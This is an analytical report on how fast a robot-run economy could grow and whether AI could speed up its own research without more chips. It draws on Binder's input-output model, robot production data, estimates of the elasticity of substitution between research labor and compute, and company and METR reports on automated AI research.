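Here *v* lists the size of each industry. For each dollar of an industry's annual output, *A* gives the goods it uses up, *B* the capital it needs (buildings and equipment), and *D* the capital that wears out each year. *I* stands for the output. The left side is the new capital that growth requires, and the right side is the output left after subtracting the goods used up and the capital worn out. Only one solution gives every industry a positive size, and its λ is the von Neumann growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ λ.

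An economy with only two industries shows how it works. One makes machines and the other makes materials, including energy:

| Needed per $1 of annual output | Machine industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines in place | $0.80 | $1.50 |
| Machines worn out each year | $0.08 | $0.15 |

Suppose the machine industry produces $100 a year. It uses $40 of materials, so the materials industry has to produce $50, of which it uses $10 itself. Together the two industries own $80 + $75 = $155 of machines, and $15.50 of these wear out each year. Replacing them leaves $84.50 of new machines to add to the stock. The growth rate is 84.5 ÷ 155, or 0.545 a year, and the economy doubles in about 15 months.

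If poorer ore doubled the number of machines the materials industry needed, the doubling time would rise to 25 months. If both industries instead ran their machines for twice as many hours, with no extra wear, it would fall to seven months.

### Results for the United States

Binder used 2017 US tables covering 398 industries, along with government data on equipment, buildings and wear. He added public roads, water systems and power utilities, which brought the total capital to about $34 trillion. He calculated the growth rate at four levels of machine use. In the table below, "full shifts" means every machine runs throughout existing working hours. "Emergency" means running around the clock with normal maintenance, as in wartime, and "nonstop" means no downtime at all. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it and adds another.

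| Doubling time in months | Current use | Full shifts | Emergency | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Similar calculations for other industrial countries mostly give doubling times of one to two years.

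Robots add little to the doubling time. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000 and replaces $260,000 of labor a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Most of the investment has to go into buildings, machinery and metal. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centers 0.5%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at current machine use would rise from 15 months to 25.

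The figures for energy look too favorable. Doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel is meant to cover both a switch to renewable power and poorer ore. But in Binder's model, an economy run entirely on solar panels with four hours of batteries takes 18 months to double at emergency use, even before construction delays, compared with 12 months in the third row of the table. Four hours of storage also isn't enough to last a night, as Binder acknowledged when a reader objected. An economy that kept burning fossil fuels could grow faster, but it would run short of oil and do great damage to the climate.

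Binder thinks other changes could shorten the doubling time to four to eight months without any new technology. Factories without people need no offices, and equipment doesn't have to last 30 years if it will soon be a tiny part of a much larger economy. Older production methods would also help. A steel mill of 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton, which is an advantage once labor is cheap. These estimates are less certain than the main result. For example, the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built come from the AI model Claude, not from measurements.

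### Changing over, and waiting for construction

Today's economy produces too little machinery and construction for such rapid growth. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to about 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the economy could make this shift without anyone's consumption falling below today's level.

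Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to enter service, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since most existing capital is either in use or, like housing, can't help build factories.

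Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. For an economy with a single industry, Binder gives this formula:

*growth rate = output per unit of capital × e^(−growth rate × delay)*

Suppose capital produces its own value every year. The economy would double in eight months if new factories started work immediately, but in 15 months if they took a year to start. Making capital ten times as productive would shorten the 15 months only to about five, because new factories would still take a year to start work.

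The same formula gives strong reason to doubt that industry could double every week. Even with a four-month delay, capital would have to produce about 6 million times its own value each year. Weekly doubling would be possible only if companies could build and equip whole factories in days.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines whether energy limits how fast industry can grow. A solar power system can't multiply faster than it generates the energy needed to build another one, which takes today's large solar farms about a year. Binder designed a much lighter system, with thin plastic panels that last a year, iron-air batteries and 1,000 km of power lines. He calculates that the system and the factories that make it could double in as little as 16 days. Nobody yet mass-produces the solar cells it needs, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to multiply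 because their supply chains are more complicated.

### Robots that factories make now

Actual robot production has mostly grown far more slowly than this. Writing for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output in 2025 and the trend since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
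| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but this is a poor guide to how fast factories could make robots if everyone wanted them. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so their growth depends on how many households want one. The six-month doubling time for humanoids is also a poor guide, because there are very few of them and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

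The supply of parts is more informative. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each large joint of a robot needs a precision gear called a reducer, which trades speed for force. A simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful.

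Gear makers can expand more easily than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometers and don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30.

The robots also need factories. A company with unlimited money could build one in six to nine months in China, but would need two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Finding people to build and run them would be fairly easy, as the plants would need only 40,000 construction workers and up to 120,000 staff.

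Wartime production is a rough guide to how quickly industry could expand. US tank output was already growing 2.6-fold a year before wartime demand surged, and then grew 4.5-fold a year. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand for capable robots took off at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are in use about four years after full automation, which is roughly compatible with these estimates. Denain and Rivière assume that people do the building, so their figures apply to the years before robots can speed up their own production.

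### Scarce machines, mines and permits

Even 398 industries are too few to show every bottleneck. In the tables, a dollar of machinery can be part of a lathe or of an ASML lithography machine, although ASML plans to expand by only about 30% a year. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could hold back the whole process. Binder replied that such chips are a small part of total capital and that companies could make up for long waits by expanding production. He conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

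The reader's objection seems strong, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop a factory. Robots also need chips. Binder assumes that matching one human brain takes about 1e15 FLOP/s, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At that rate, running 10 million robots would take about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of all those sold by the end of 2025. If each robot needed ten times as much computing power, the total would be 50 million. Some robots might be able to use older types of chip, which would reduce demand on the most advanced chip factories.

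Mining is a smaller problem at first. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 40% more capital per ton if the economy doubled and about 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. By then, miners would be approaching ore so poor that the energy needed to extract the metal jumps at least a hundredfold. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful.

Reaching a petawatt would take much more than tenfold growth. At that scale, even Binder's lightweight solar system would need 884 million tons of copper, about 90% of known reserves, and 14 times the known reserves of iodine. Seawater contains more iodine, but extracting it would cost more.

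These estimates cover how much equipment a mine needs, but companies also have to find deposits and get permission to dig. Binder's fastest scenarios leave out permits. They also include the time to make a product but not the wait to buy one, so a large transformer takes three months, whereas American buyers recently waited two to five years. Ignoring queues is reasonable for an economy in which every industry has already expanded to match the others, but queues are the main problem during the changeover.

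Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because robot factories could move to a more welcoming state or country. That works for an assembly plant, but less well for a mine, which has to be where the ore is, or for equipment that only one company knows how to make.

Some economists make a broader version of the same argument, based on "weak links", which are tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links limit the explosive growth that automation might otherwise cause. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have automated the remaining tasks. But 20-fold growth is only a little more than four doublings. By the same reasoning, growing 33,000-fold without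 more workers would require automating all but one task in 33,000.

### From 30 gigawatts to a petawatt

A petawatt of AI computing is 15 doublings away from the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025. How long that takes depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Binder's estimate with redesigned production | 7.5 years |
| 1 year | Binder's main result, all output reinvested | 15 years |
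| 20 months | Binder's estimate with half of output reinvested | 25 years |
| 3 years | Average growth of robot production since 2022 | 45 years |

The 15-year path continues the recent trend in AI's power demand. That trend has been possible because AI still uses only a small share of electricity and can grow by taking a larger one.

Once AI used as much electricity as the world now generates, the energy supply would have to double about eight times to reach a petawatt. By Binder's figures, the first two doublings would take 6.6 years if half of output were reinvested and new capital came with a six-month delay. The other six would take about ten more years, at 20 months each. A petawatt would therefore be possible roughly 17 years after robots learned to do all physical work, if no single machine or mineral limited growth.

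A forum post sharing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder's calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The calculations also don't give a starting date, and Binder says nobody knows whether AI capable of running such an economy will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

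## Whether AI can improve itself without more hardware

Even if robots learned to build chip factories, the first of those factories would take years to open. AI might speed up its own development sooner by improving the software that runs on existing chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops in which better AI helps to produce even better AI. The times for chips below are based on Nvidia's recent releases and TSMC's construction schedules.

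| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the programs around a model | Weeks to months |
| Chip technology | Chip designs | About two years, plus months of manufacturing |
| Chip production | The number of factories | Two to three years |

Only the software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers can use a better training method in their next experiment, although a new frontier model still needs a training run of 100 days or more. A better chip design is no use until a factory makes it, and the factories are already short of wafers and memory. If the software loop were strong enough, AI could become far more capable before the limits on power and chips eased.

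Better software already accounts for much of AI's improvement. Researchers measure it by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability needs half as much training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain since 2019 at about 700-fold for a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. It cites estimates of recent progress that range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

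But companies made these gains while buying more chips every year. To test a new method, researchers usually train models with and without it and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and unreleased models.

### When researchers can replace experiments

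Suppose a company could suddenly run enough AI researchers to do 100 times as much research work, but had no additional chips for experiments. How much faster it would progress depends on how far better ideas and more careful planning can make up for the experiments it can't run.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how well one input can replace another. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

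*R = (aLʳ + (1 − a)Kʳ)^(1/r)*

*elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − r)*

*R* is the pace of research, *L* is research labor, *K* is the compute available for experiments and *a* is the weight of labor. *R*, *L* and *K* all start at 1, so *R* = 10 means ten times today's pace.

Suppose that *a* = 0.5 and compute stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes *R* = 2*L* ÷ (*L* + 1). Ten times as much labor then gives 1.8 times the progress, a hundred times as much gives 1.98 times, and no amount gives more than twice. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes *R* = √*L*, so a hundred times as much labor gives ten times the progress.

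| Elasticity | *r* | Pace with 100 times the labor | With a million times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity is below 1, compute always limits how much research can speed up. But if it is only just below 1, the limit is so high that research could speed up enormously before reaching it.

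The ceiling also depends on labor's weight, *a*, which is usually assumed to be 0.5. If companies spend sensibly, *a* should roughly match labor's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Setting *a* to one third lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 at an elasticity of 0.83.

A faster pace of research at the start doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this to the formula:

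*improvement in algorithms = constant × A^φ × R^λ*

*A* is the quality of existing algorithms, and φ describes how it affects the search for new ones. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If the elasticity is above 1, progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, *R* eventually reaches its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

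### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the rental price of compute and the amount used for research.

The method estimates the elasticity from how much more compute a company uses per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

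On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other. A second version, in which the important input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest AI models, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

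The two versions disagree because the price of a FLOP fell sharply, while training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute is priced per FLOP, they were buying more of an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when it is a good replacement for labor. If it is priced per experiment, they were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

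Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The Epoch AI figure for the same company and year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time.

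The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would imply a ceiling.

### Reasons to expect a weak bottleneck

Estimates from other industries suggest that hardware would be a strong bottleneck. Epoch AI has cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and equipment in US manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, a fixed supply of hardware would limit research to about six times today's pace. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds with several reasons to expect compute to matter less in AI research than equipment does in a factory.

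The factory figures come from studies in which the ratio of labor to equipment typically varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. The estimates also tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize to make better use of whatever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganize that way in days or weeks.

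The factory studies also count workers without measuring their skill. AIs doing research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one, and the median answer was six times. The sample is very small, but if the guesses are roughly right, a sixfold ceiling on the speedup from unlimited superhuman labor is too low.

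Davidson also argues that researchers can run more experiments without more chips, because better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. If an algorithm doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

Skeptics reply that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training run. They argue that more efficient algorithms don't let a company run more of these experiments, because once it can train a better model with the same chips, it will want to test its ideas on models of that quality. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

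That is good evidence against the strictest version of the skeptics' claim, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute for experiments grew enormously over the same ten years.

Companies may also have several ways to improve AI, some of which need little compute. They could learn more from small experiments, stop bad experiments sooner, produce better training data or write better software around the model. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of these.

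Davidson concludes that *r* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83 to 1. He rejects most of the estimates from other industries, mainly because they imply that even unlimited, extremely intelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, which he finds implausible. A skeptic who finds a tenfold ceiling plausible has little reason to accept his range.

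Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that companies could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, that increase would take more than ten years. In another Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress.

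### Algorithms that only help large models

All these calculations treat better algorithms as a substitute for more chips, so that doubling either has the same effect. In recent work that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. This casts doubt on the assumption, because much of the apparent progress in software may have depended on using more compute at the same time.

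Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

*capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T*

*A* is again the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithm. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would make rapid progress for a while and then stop.

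AI companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that worked well on large models. They had little reason to develop methods for small training runs and no way to test ones that needed more compute than they had. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for different methods. University researchers, who have always had less compute, already look for such methods to some extent. Nobody knows how much progress this would produce, since the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

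### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached a self-sustaining acceleration, in which it would keep speeding up even if companies added no more staff or chips. They combine three quantities:

*return to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1*

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of AI models into one score. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. For progress to accelerate by itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore more than double research effort, which means raising it by more than roughly 15% per point.

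The best available estimate is that each additional point raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. For a gain of 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

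Both numbers could easily be wrong. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's work rather than the whole research process. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total research productivity by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

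Anthropic's own assessment is also lower than its engineers'. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even a doubling over 16 points would be only 4.4% per point, below the lowest of these thresholds. On present evidence, the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself, although the newest models may add more per point than this average.

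Better models also bring in revenue, which a company can spend on more chips and data to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than improvement through software alone, and the company must wait in the same factory queues as any other chip buyer.

### What the companies report about themselves

The AI companies publish most of the direct evidence, and they have an interest in how it looks. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI did large pieces under close direction, or more than that. It did not work entirely without people in any area.

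To calculate the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic's own models therefore did the grading, and no outsider has checked the result.

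OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern," which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, it had met a goal it set the year before, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures measure how much work it hands to agents, which isn't the same as how many researchers the agents could replace.

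Automating a large share of tasks may also produce only a small speedup. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company thinks shortages of energy or chips are unlikely to stall progress, since it sees no sign of a slowdown so far. But in its scenario for full self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, compute determines the speed of progress, according to gentic.news.

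METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

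### A test with cheap experiments

METR has also measured how well AI agents do research on their own. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it called the figure very uncertain. The Decoder reports that most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

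Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off after the first few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent like these to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. Running the same robot for longer doesn't help once it has picked the apples within reach, but a better robot can reach higher.

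Experiments on NanoGPT need little compute, so a shortage of it probably isn't what stopped the agents. They seem to have run out of useful ideas, at least on a program that people had already improved many times. For agents like these, more compute would help less than better judgment, but compute could become the tighter limit as their judgment improves.

AI systems that do research also use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably very small, but when the stock of chips is fixed, each additional AI researcher leaves less compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer economic model, covers only when AI can replace human research labor and deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

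### How a company could find out

The companies' measurements show AI doing a growing share of research labor. None of them can settle whether compute limits self-improvement, because the supply of chips was growing at the same time. Measuring how well labor replaces compute would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Using AI agents as the extra labor would make the experiment cheaper. A company could also ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still.

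CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Two members of Cunningham's group write in a note for METR that they find no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Any such experiment would need to change the amount of labor by much more than a factor of two. With *a* = 0.5 and fixed compute, doubling the labor makes research 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46 times as fast at an elasticity of 2. Research progress is too irregular for that difference to be detected. With ten times the labor, research would be 1.8 and 4.3 times as fast, respectively. A company could test this by running ten times as many agents, though it could not hire ten times as many good researchers for a trial.
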